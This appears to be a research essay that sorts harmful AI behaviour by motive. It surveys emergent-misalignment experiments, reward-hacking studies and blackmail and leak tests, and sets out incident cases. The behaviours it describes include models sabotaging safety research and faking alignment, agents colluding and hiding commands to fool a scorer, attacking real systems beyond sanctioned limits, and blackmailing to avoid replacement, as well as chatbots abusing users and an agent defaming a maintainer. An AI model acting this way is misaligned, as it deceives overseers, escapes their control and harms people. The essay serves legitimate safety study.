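Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, described the control experiments in a talk (Evans, in *Emergent Misalignment*). Models trained on secure code showed no misalignment. In another control, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it and given a reason, such as a class on computer security. These models showed almost no misalignment. So insecure code doesn't cause the effect by itself, and it also matters that the assistant slips the flaw into code for a user who doesn't know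 about it.

Evans's explanation is that a malicious assistant is much more likely than a well-meaning one to give a novice bad code. Each training step that makes bad code more likely therefore also makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The model could learn to be malicious only when writing code, but every training example is bad code, so nothing in the data pushes it to stay decent elsewhere.

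We can make the argument more precise by treating each training example $x$ as evidence about whether the assistant is malicious ($M$) or ordinary ($O$):

$$\frac{P(M \mid x)}{P(O \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid M)}{P(x \mid O)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(O)}.$$

Suppose a malicious assistant would hide a flaw in half of its answers to novices, and an ordinary assistant would do so in 1%. Each answer with a hidden flaw then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user asks for flawed code for a class, both assistants would supply it, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation. If it did, thousands of answers with hidden flaws would leave no doubt that the assistant was malicious, but the fine-tuned GPT-4o still gave normal answers most of the time.

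Training on data other than code can have a similar effect. Betley's group found this with lists of numbers that have ugly associations, such as 666 and 1488. When they asked that model how to make a quick buck, it answered, "Scam, steal, lie, cheat, manipulate." Other researchers trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and found rates of up to 40% on the original eight questions. The fair comparison is therefore with the 20% rate, not 5.9%.

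Some of the malicious answers describe harm as a means to an end. When the researchers asked the insecure-code model for its wish, it wrote that it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it, because that would keep it safe. Other answers describe harm that serves no such purpose. Schreiber and Goldstein had DeepSeek-V3.1 complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, the model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it wrote that it would find the person, pull out a gun and "make them beg for their life before pulling the trigger". The begging serves no purpose except to add suffering, although the model only wrote about revenge and didn't take any.

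### A referee asks about motive

An anonymous referee for Nature noticed the same difference. The referee wrote that research on misalignment had focused on models that want to harm humans for instrumental reasons, such as their own survival. Some of the new answers fitted that pattern, but others expressed misanthropy as a terminal value, for example by "declaring pleasure in human suffering". The referee thought this was especially important to understand and perhaps new in experimental work, and regretted that the paper grouped both kinds together as misalignment.

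Betley and colleagues agreed that this was an interesting aspect of their results. They wrote that there was "plenty of evidence" that the models misbehaved "for the sake of that behavior itself", and pointed to outrageous answers with no apparent purpose. But they declined to conclude that the models had goals. They thought it very hard to discuss these models' goals or motivations meaningfully, and said they had deliberately made claims only about behaviour.

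Their main reason was that the behaviour didn't look goal-directed. In one test, it made no important difference whether prompts told the models they would get points or lose them. The reply mentions this test only in passing and gives no rates.

The test is a rough way to check whether an act would have happened without the gain. If the models had misbehaved to earn points, the threat of losing points should have reduced the misbehaviour. The result is therefore evidence that they weren't misbehaving to earn points. It doesn't favour the idea that they valued harm for itself over the remaining explanations, though. A model playing a villain or repeating a habit might also ignore the points, as would one that paid little attention to that part of the prompt.

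The models' inconsistency is also a reason to doubt that they valued harm. Evans told Quanta Magazine, "They're not coherent." An agent that wanted people to suffer would presumably pursue that fairly consistently, but these models usually gave decent answers to the same questions that sometimes drew harmful ones.

The referee accepted the reply and the paper's longer discussion of "toxic" characters, and recommended publication. The referee also mentioned a resemblance to the "MechaHitler" posts by xAI's chatbot Grok.

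A second referee called the word "emergent" hype and saw too little evidence that the models had learned a malicious persona, since only a minority of their answers were malicious. The referee also suggested that the models had simply inferred a hidden objective from their training and carried it over to other conversations. Betley and colleagues replied that the misbehaviour was too varied to suggest any single objective, and added a sentence to the paper describing it as diffuse and not goal-directed. They thought the persona explanation had become stronger since the first version, largely because of work at OpenAI.

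### The toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what fine-tuning changes inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a great many separate *features*. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Theirs had 2.1 million. The search went as follows:

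1. They gave the same 44 questions to the original GPT-4o and to versions fine-tuned on bad advice. For each feature $j$, they calculated the change in its average activity, $\Delta_j = \bar{f}_j^{\text{ after}} - \bar{f}_j^{\text{ before}}$.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They steered with each of these. If a feature helps to cause the malice, adding it should make the original model malicious, and subtracting it should improve a malicious one.
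4. They read the texts that most strongly activated the ten most powerful features.

The most powerful feature was named "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by asking the model to play a character. Adding the feature made the ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated every malicious model in the study from every harmless one.

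This supports the view that the model learned the villain character in pretraining and that fine-tuning made it more likely to appear. Two experiments by Wang and colleagues also support this view. In the first, they trained OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, by rewarding it for bad answers. The only feedback was a number, so the training didn't show the model how a malicious assistant talks, but the model still became broadly malicious and sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning. In the second, training on only 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malice from a GPT-4o that had trained on 6,000 insecure ones.

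By this account, the antifreeze muffins are an example of harm done while playing a copied role. That role may not be hateful. Many of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice, so some of the answers may be closer to tasteless jokes than to cruelty.

Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the toxic persona seeks harm for its own sake. Their definition of misalignment includes wanting to harm or control people and promoting illegal or unethical acts. A model could score as highly misaligned by recommending bank robbery to someone who needs money.

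### From cheating to sabotage

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but many accidentally reward models for cheating. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effects of cheating. They gave a test model hints about how to cheat in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its released models. Nobody rewarded the model for malice, unlike in the case of the flipped reward sign. Amodei cites this experiment as evidence that training can make a model destructive.

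The misbehaviour spread well beyond coding. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat went on to cooperate with malicious actors, reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and sabotage safety research. Futurism reports that the model also told a user that bleach is safe to drink, and quotes MacDiarmid calling the model "quite evil". IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that ordinary safety training on chats made the model behave well in chats, but that it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent.

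Most of this behavior would be useful to an AI with a plan. A model trying to get high scores has a reason to sabotage research that might stop it from cheating. The advice about bleach is different because the model gains nothing from poisoning a user. The advice could have been a simple error, but a model that capable would not normally make it.

Jose and Stastny repeated the core of the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable kept the cheating from leading to broader misalignment.

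They also tried to change the model's view of cheating beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended it in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't read the documents. A model's stated opinion of an act is evidently a poor guide to what it will learn from doing it.

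These results support the link between cheating and broader misconduct but have less bearing on harm that doesn't benefit the AI. In one of the three evaluations, the model could use blackmail to stop a new system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague so that its firm would expand the model's role. Both acts would benefit the model. The third evaluation covered a wider mix of misconduct and didn't separate it by motive.

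A newer Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, gives the sceptics better evidence. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 production environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy whatever was grading it. It appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader and no misconduct that would earn a high reward, which is almost exactly what we would expect if it did harm as a means to reward.

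Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight. It scored zero on their test of broad malice, though its toxic persona feature had become more active. Training a model to cheat may therefore move it some way towards a malicious character without making it act maliciously, and so far the resulting harm has been mostly instrumental.

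### Lost refusals and contextual cues

Nature's second referee thought that training on insecure code might disable refusal without making the model malicious. Earlier research had shown that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal activity. On this account, a model that no longer refuses requests would misbehave on every subject.

There is strong evidence that the malice doesn't come from losing refusals. As Evans points out, the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, as it had with the napalm recipe. Betley's group also compared it with a model they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, which accepted more of them but almost never gave malicious answers to harmless questions. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. It wasn't broadly malicious to begin with, and training it on bad advice made it about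 as malicious as the ordinary version became after the same training.

The referee's other suggestion has held up better. When a user mentions a computer security class, this friendly context might outweigh whatever the model learned from the bad code, and the model might misbehave where such cues are missing. On this account, the model may not recognise deception at all.

Context strongly affects how often the malice appears. Evans reports that it became more frequent when the researchers put their questions in the format of the coding tasks. They could also tie it to a trigger, so that the model seemed fine until the trigger appeared in a prompt. Before any fine-tuning, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 ordinary prompts were from the training examples in a model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more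 evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance is probably a weaker predictor for any single prompt.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They see these results as a rebuttal of the persona explanation, because a model they told to be evil was no more evil on nearby prompts than on distant ones.

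This rules out a complete change of character, but the same pattern would appear if a character became more likely as a conversation looked more like the training data. Cues also can't explain why the answers are malicious in particular, because similarity to a coding exercise might explain insecure code but not praise for the Nazis.

### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart and play them consistently. In the toxic-persona account, fine-tuning leaves that ability intact and shifts the model toward a worse character.

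Researchers had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each person answered each of 30 questions ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers, compared with 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Training on insecure code also made its answers less consistent. Repeated answers differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 pairs of person and question, compared with two pairs after training on secure code. The models' general knowledge didn't measurably decline, so they hadn't just become less capable.

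One result is hard to explain if the insecure-code models have simply taken on a villain's character. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models gave low scores to caring and fairness. The insecure-code models, which weren't told to play a character, mostly still gave them high scores. But they tended to score everything high, so their scores for caring and fairness are better evidence of confusion than of kindness.

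The collapse account explains the inconsistency well, but it has two weaknesses. First, consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but also by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the damage comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Second, a model that can't keep its characters apart should be erratic, but not necessarily cruel. The steering experiments address the cruelty directly, since adding one feature produced malice in a model that hadn't been fine-tuned on bad data. Costa and Vicente themselves say both changes can happen together, which seems the most likely explanation for now.

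If they are right, a model with emergent misalignment is unlikely to hold a grudge. It would be more likely to say something vicious at random, and it would have trouble carrying out a long campaign.

### Whether newer models still show it

The effect is less consistent than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They attribute it to overtraining, because the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the malice became detectable. But Evans saw a gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models very early in training. The two findings may be compatible, since a small early gap could easily be statistically insignificant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

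The broadest recent test comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data. If $r$ is how often a behaviour occurred before fine-tuning and $r'$ how often it occurred afterwards, the score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A rise from 20% to 60% would therefore score 0.5. Abusive content and anti-human sentiment are the behaviours closest to cruelty. Six of the eight models scored as follows:

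| Model | All eight behaviours | Abusive content | Anti-human sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two newest models, at the bottom, barely became more abusive. This is encouraging, but Qwen3.8 may have scored zero because the fine-tuning left part of its unusual architecture untouched and so had less effect. Gemma 4 did become considerably more deceptive, with a score of 0.43.

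Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code, the dataset in which this effect was first found, gave on average no malicious answers to the original eight questions. When Costa and Vicente trained the much larger Qwen3.5 397B on the same kind of data, its alignment score fell from 89 to 54 out of 100, compared with 84 after training on secure code. They used training steps 20 times as large, which may account for part of the difference between the studies. The score of 54 is also an average over only 140 of the model's 240 answers, because the rest didn't receive a valid score.

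Domingues and colleagues tested only open models, and the newest closed model Costa and Vicente tested was GPT-4.1, so neither study shows how the strongest closed models would respond.

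## Classifying red-team findings and real incidents by motive

The malicious answers in the fine-tuning experiments came from models that researchers had altered on purpose. Chatbots and agents that nobody had tried to corrupt have also threatened people, abused them and attacked their computers. This section tries to sort six well-documented cases from 2023 to 2026 by motive. In four, an AI threatened or verbally abused someone. In the other two, AI agents targeted outsiders while being tested.

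Each case gets the same four questions: what the AI stood to gain, whether the act set back the AI's own aim, whether the AI continued after reaching or losing that aim, and whether it would have done the same with nothing to gain. The last is usually the hardest to answer, because outsiders can rarely rerun a public incident with the gain removed.

### Three hostile chatbots

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to early users in February 2023, and within days some were posting its threats online. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the chatbot's confidential instructions, asked what it thought of him. It replied that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him, then deleted the message. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it said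 it loved him and insisted that he didn't love his wife.

The reply to von Hagen could have had a purpose, since even an empty threat might discourage him from publishing more. But self-protection doesn't explain the conversation with Roose, because his marriage didn't threaten the chatbot. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that it tended to answer in the tone of the questions. The company soon limited conversations to five questions. Roose had invited a dark tone by asking about the chatbot's "shadow self", the Jungian term for the hidden part of a person. If the hostility depended on length and tone, it is best coded as a copied role, meaning that the model continued a dialogue that had come to read like a story about a dangerous machine.

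In the second case, from November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults when it told him that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. The public transcript is a series of homework questions, with no request for abuse. The message served no instrumental goal and worked against Gemini's only task, which was to answer the question.

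Google called the reply nonsensical and said it had broken the company's policies. If the reply was just a malfunction, it counts as an error rather than as harm without a payoff. But the message was coherent. It addressed one person, listed reasons why he was worthless and ended with a plea, as someone might write when they want to wound. The model seems more likely to have copied cruel writing than to have failed at random, but a single message is too little evidence to decide, so a careful coder would record the class as "unknown".

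On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked a Jewish-sounding surname to hatred of white people. xAI apologised and said a code change had activated outdated instructions for 16 hours. The instructions were to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, reply like a human, keep things engaging and not worry about offending people who are politically correct. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo users' extremist views and that the underlying model was not the cause.

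This account also points to a copied role. It fits less well with emergent misalignment, although a character learned in fine-tuning could in principle need certain instructions to bring it out. A more serious alternative is that the antisemitic posts may have served an assigned aim, since Grok was instructed to write engaging replies and outrage is engaging. xAI said it had run experiments to find which lines of the instructions were responsible, which comes close to answering the fourth question. But the lines it identified included both the one about tone and the one about engagement, so the result doesn't separate the two readings. The explanation may also be biased, because it comes from xAI, which had the most to lose.

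None of these chatbots is known to have looked for another way to hurt its target. Bing kept returning to Roose's marriage after he changed the subject, but only within that conversation. The lack of such attempts is fairly weak evidence against harm valued for itself, since a chatbot can do little except answer the next message.

### MJ Rathbun and the rejected code

MJ Rathbun was an AI agent that ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work on its own from someone's computer. In February 2026, it submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved in each contribution.

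Shambaugh recounts that the agent then researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom" (*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, The Shamblog, 2026). The article presented invented details as fact.

Shambaugh first read the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the agent's code, which would make the harm a means to an end. The agent ended the article by asking whether "gatekeepers" like him should decide who gets to contribute, and in a second post it listed "Research is weaponizable" as a lesson. The tactic had some chance of working, since about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

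The article also looks like retaliation. It came after the rejection, and another of the agent's lessons was to "Fight back". The public abuse probably made it harder for the agent to get its code accepted, especially since it hoped to contribute to many other projects run by volunteers. But that doesn't prove spite, because the agent may have misjudged how people would react. It later apologised and went on submitting code elsewhere, which counts against a lasting grudge.

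A third possibility is that the agent copied a genre. Rejected contributors have written angry posts about maintainers for decades, and the agent's post had the usual elements, including accusations of hypocrisy and ego. Shambaugh, who knows the case best, leaned toward this view in his interview with Weiss a month after the attack, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. He said the agent's instructions had put it in a very human frame of mind, and that the internet has examples of people in that frame of mind lashing out. But he also supported the other two readings in the same interview, calling the case "retaliatory" and saying the agent had decided to go through a human to reach its goal.

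The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and published SOUL.md, the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it, and to champion free speech. It also contained the advice "charm over cruelty". "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being an asshole or leaking private information and allowed everything else.

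The file contained no instruction to attack anyone. But a character with these traits would probably take a rejection as an insult and feel obliged to respond, which makes it more plausible that the agent was copying a role.

The operator's day-to-day instructions were brief. He had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment on its code, he usually told it to respond without asking him, according to the copy of his statement in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He denied that he had ordered the attack or read it in advance. One line of that copy says he "did tell it what to say", but the surrounding denials suggest that he left out a "not". He says he told the agent to act more professionally after it told him about the negative feedback. He let it run for six days after the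 article appeared.

We also can't be sure who wrote the instructions. The file invited the agent to revise it, and the operator said he couldn't tell which model had added or changed some of the lines, including the one about not standing down. He suspected these lines had changed after he connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If so, the models partly created the agent's aggressive character.

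A human may have been more involved than the operator admits. In a follow-up post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh used the agent's public activity log to show that it worked for 59 hours straight and published the attack eight hours in. No human was typing for all of that time, but somebody could have stepped in for an hour or two around the attack. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that Shambaugh put the chance of a human posing as an AI at 5% and thought it most likely that the agent had acted alone.

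The best code for the motive is "mixed". If the agent was copying the role of a character who feels wronged, that would explain its anger even if it also hoped to get its code accepted, because such a character can attack someone both to get even and to get his way. The expected gain is unknown. Nobody can rerun the original agent because the operator deleted its machine. Researchers could put the same file into a new agent, but the operator had switched between models from several companies, and it isn't clear which model wrote the article.

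### Attacks in pursuit of a task

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did far more damage than any of the hostile speech, and its motive is clearer. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack (Cotra, 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most of the attackers were trying to get information about the automated scorer so that they could fool it.

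This is harm as a means, but a coder could misclassify it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to test ideas for the others, often after their peers had pressed them to. A coder who looked at only one of these agents would record that its act set back its own aim, which normally counts against harm as a means. But the act benefited the group. Coders estimating what an act gained therefore have to include the aims of other agents the AI is trying to help, or they will classify acts done out of loyalty as spite.

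There is some role-play here too. Cotra writes that the agents pressured each other "in a very human way". They may have slipped into acting like a gang of hackers, which might explain how they talked to each other, but role-play alone doesn't explain why they kept working on the scorer.

The agents' messages to each other are better evidence of motive than an explanation written for a supervisor, because the agents relied on them to divide up the work. The messages are still imperfect evidence, because in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent had disguised a command it ran, apparently to test ways of fooling the scorer.

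The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later the same month. Agents were supposed to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. They had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these, in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

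In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its task. For some agents, mistakes in the prompts had made the exercise seem unsolvable within its limits, which gave them a reason to look outside. Others went outside even though they had all the instructions they needed for the intended solution. Need is a weaker explanation for these agents, but they could still have been taking a shortcut, and AISI reports nothing to suggest that any agent was trying to make the maintainer suffer.

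The Mythos 5 agent and MJ Rathbun were both trying to get a volunteer to accept their code. The Mythos 5 agent invented supporters and, when someone challenged it publicly, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. MJ Rathbun publicly insulted its maintainer. An agent that only wants approval has good reason to be charming, so the contrast suggests that pressure to get the code accepted doesn't fully explain the matplotlib case. However, the two agents probably ran on different models, and MJ Rathbun may just have been clumsier.

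The main alternative explanation for the AISI case is that Mythos 5 mistakenly but sincerely believed the people were part of the simulation. It often wrote that they were. But *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model gave invalid reasons for this belief. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

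That seriously weakens the excuse, but it doesn't reveal the motive, because an AI that wanted to hurt people would also attack when it expected real harm. Better evidence that the agent was indifferent is that all its actions against the maintainer were steps towards getting the code approved.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that in one of them, a model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed. Anthropic found biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and also "recklessness", which it defines as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

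Newer models haven't necessarily improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this model attacked outside targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models, although its only instruction was to complete a security exercise.

### What gets into the record

An incident becomes known only if somebody notices and discloses it, and this affects the two kinds of harm differently. AISI caught its agents because its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system, but an AI that writes something cruel to a user doesn't trigger that kind of security alert.

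The incidents Anthropic found depended on which transcripts it searched. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access and contained one of the four incidents. A second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as bad. That is reassuring about break-ins, but the first stage of the second search looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a vicious reply in an ordinary chat.

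Records of hostile speech by AI depend heavily on victims who are willing to publish. *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists six reports on the agent MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh, the agent's target, wrote four of them. Ars Technica retracted a fifth because it contained quotations from him that an AI had made up. If the agent had picked someone with less time or technical knowledge, there might be no record of the incident.

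The opposite bias exists too. International news covers a chatbot that tells a student to die but not the millions of polite answers chatbots give. Both goal-driven cases come from tests that gave agents a difficult goal and relaxed the usual safeguards, so we should expect such tests to reveal mostly goal-driven harm.

System cards, the test reports that developers publish with new models, could correct some of this because they can include the uneventful conversations. OpenAI's cards score how well a model avoids hateful or threatening text when a prompt tries to draw it out, which measures whether the model gives in to a user. Anthropic says its earlier cards described milder forms of the biased reasoning and recklessness in its four incidents, but those involve not caring who gets hurt rather than cruelty. A rate of unprompted cruelty would be more useful than either for judging how often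 models do harm without a payoff. Gemini's message to Reddy would count toward that rate, but Grok's posts would not, because its instructions and the users it was answering both encouraged them.

Three of the six cases look payoff-free, but that share means little because hostile speech was one of the reasons for choosing them. The share of serious harm that looks payoff-free is more useful, and it is zero if "serious" means breaking into other people's systems or trying to. Both such cases were goal-driven, and so were Anthropic's four incidents.

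Six incidents can't rule out very much. If 39% of all such attacks were payoff-free, the chance that six independent ones would all be goal-driven is

$$(1 - 0.39)^6 \approx 0.05,$$

or about one in twenty. These six are neither independent nor a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger. A broader definition of "serious" could also include Grok's posts, which reached a large public audience, and the attack on Shambaugh. That would make one of eight incidents payoff-free and one mixed. Even then, Shambaugh told Weiss that he didn't consider the article libellous and that it hadn't bothered him personally. What worried him was that the same thing could happen to many other people at once.

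On this evidence, sceptics can argue more convincingly that such harm is not serious than that it is rare. The table leaves out the fourth question, on which there is little public evidence.

| Case | Expected gain | Set back its own aim? | Continued afterwards? | Best coding | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 2023 | None clear | Yes | Only within a conversation | Copied role | Protecting its instructions |
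| Gemini, 2024 | None | Yes | No | Unknown, perhaps copied cruelty | Plain error |
| Grok, 2025 | Perhaps attention | Unclear | Until xAI stepped in | Copied role | Means to engagement |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | Perhaps accepted code | Probably | No, it apologised | Mixed: copied role and pressure | Retaliation |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Information about the scorer | For some agents, but not the group | No sign of it | Harm as a means | Copied role |
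| AISI test, 2026 | A solved exercise | No | No sign of it | Harm as a means | Plain error |

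## Testing whether harm persists when the payoff is removed

Nobody can rerun most public incidents with the gain taken away, but researchers can do this in a simulation as often as they like. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a harmful act that a reader of the transcript can easily recognise, such as sending the manager's secret to someone outside the company.
2. Write a scenario in which the act would help the AI. For example, the manager plans to shut the AI down on Friday, and a scandal would probably force her out before then.
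3. Copy the scenario and change only what makes the act useful. Nobody plans a shutdown any more, but the affair, the mailbox and the AI's assigned work stay the same.
4. Run both versions many times with the same model and settings, and compare how often the act occurs.

A leak suits this test better than blackmail because blackmail includes a demand. Giving the AI nothing to demand would remove the act along with the payoff.

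Take the earlier example of a model that leaks the secret in 40 of 100 runs with the gain and in 10 of 100 without it. Thirty percentage points then depend on the gain, give or take about 11 for chance. The other ten could come from spite, a copied role, a habit or an error. More versions of the no-gain scenario can help to tell these apart:

| Change to the no-gain scenario | What the result would suggest |
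|---|---|
| Replace the secret with a lunch menu | If the model sends out the menu just as often, it is making errors with email |
| Give the AI a different name and personality | If the leaks stop, the model was probably copying a role |
| Make the scenario look less like the model's training tasks | If the leaks stop, they were probably a habit |
| Make each leak set back the AI's own work | If leaks grow rarer as the cost rises but don't stop at once, the AI may value the harm |

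The lunch menu adapts an idea from *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that many studies of scheming AI lack a proper control condition and treat any departure from perfect behaviour as a sign of bad intent. For example, a model given contradictory instructions about being shut down may waver between them, but it might waver just as much if the instructions were about which of two desserts to recommend.

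### Blackmail and leaking without an assigned goal

Anthropic's 2025 agentic-misalignment experiments are the best-known tests of harm under pressure. A model had access to a fictional company's email and learned that the company was about to replace or restrict it. Depending on the scenario, it could blackmail an executive, leak confidential documents or cancel an emergency alert. Models from many developers misbehaved, and Kutasov and colleagues put the highest blackmail rate at 96%, for Claude Opus 4. The experimenters acknowledged, as Summerfield and colleagues point out, that the scenario behind this figure closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

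To learn about motive, we need to know what happens when the reasons for harm are removed. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMI*, reran the scenarios on six open models, with 25 runs of each version. In every run counted below, the company planned to replace the model, but only some versions gave the model an explicit goal.

| Model | Blackmail, with goal | Blackmail, no goal | Leak, with goal | Leak, no goal |
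|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 76% | 64% | 96% | 4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0% | 4% | 76% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 44% | 12% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 12% |

For most of these models, leaking nearly stopped when the goal was removed. Qwen 3.5 27B leaked in 24 of 25 runs with a goal and in only one run without, as we would expect if the harm were a means to the goal.

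The same model blackmailed 64% of the time without a goal, 12 points less than with one, and that gap could easily be chance. But the model still faced replacement, which blackmail might have prevented, so the 64% shouldn't be counted as harm without a payoff. The model faced replacement or restriction in all 12 versions that Lasnier and colleagues ran. The comparison can therefore show how much a goal matters, but not what a model does when it has neither a goal nor a threat.

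OLMo 3 7B leaked in four runs with a goal and three without, so its leaks hardly seem to depend on the goal. It was also the worst of the six models at ordinary agent tasks, which makes error a better explanation than malice. In the table, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 3.1 32B never leaked without a goal, but they leaked without one in all 25 runs when the researchers steered them strongly toward trusting users and tool outputs. A model may therefore do pointless damage through misplaced trust rather than malice.

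### Harm to protect an assigned goal

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) conducted a more systematic study in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to create 252 conflicts in which a model had to either do the harm or lose the goal. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Jaipersaud and Creager first had the model compare goals with each other and harms with each other. This gave each goal a score for importance, $G$, and each harm a score for severity, $H$. They then predicted how strongly the model would lean toward harm in each conflict, $d$, with

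$$d \approx a + bG - cH,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to the data. This simple rule explained about 56% of the variation in conflicts that they had held back from the fitting. Importance alone explained 23%, and severity alone explained 30%.

The model leaned further toward harm when it had rated the goal as more important, which again fits harm being a means to an end. But a goal was at stake in all 252 conflicts, so the study had no condition without a payoff. We can't estimate one by extending the line, because the importance scores only rank goals against each other and no score means that nothing is at stake. Adding harms that protect no goal would fill this gap with fairly little extra work.

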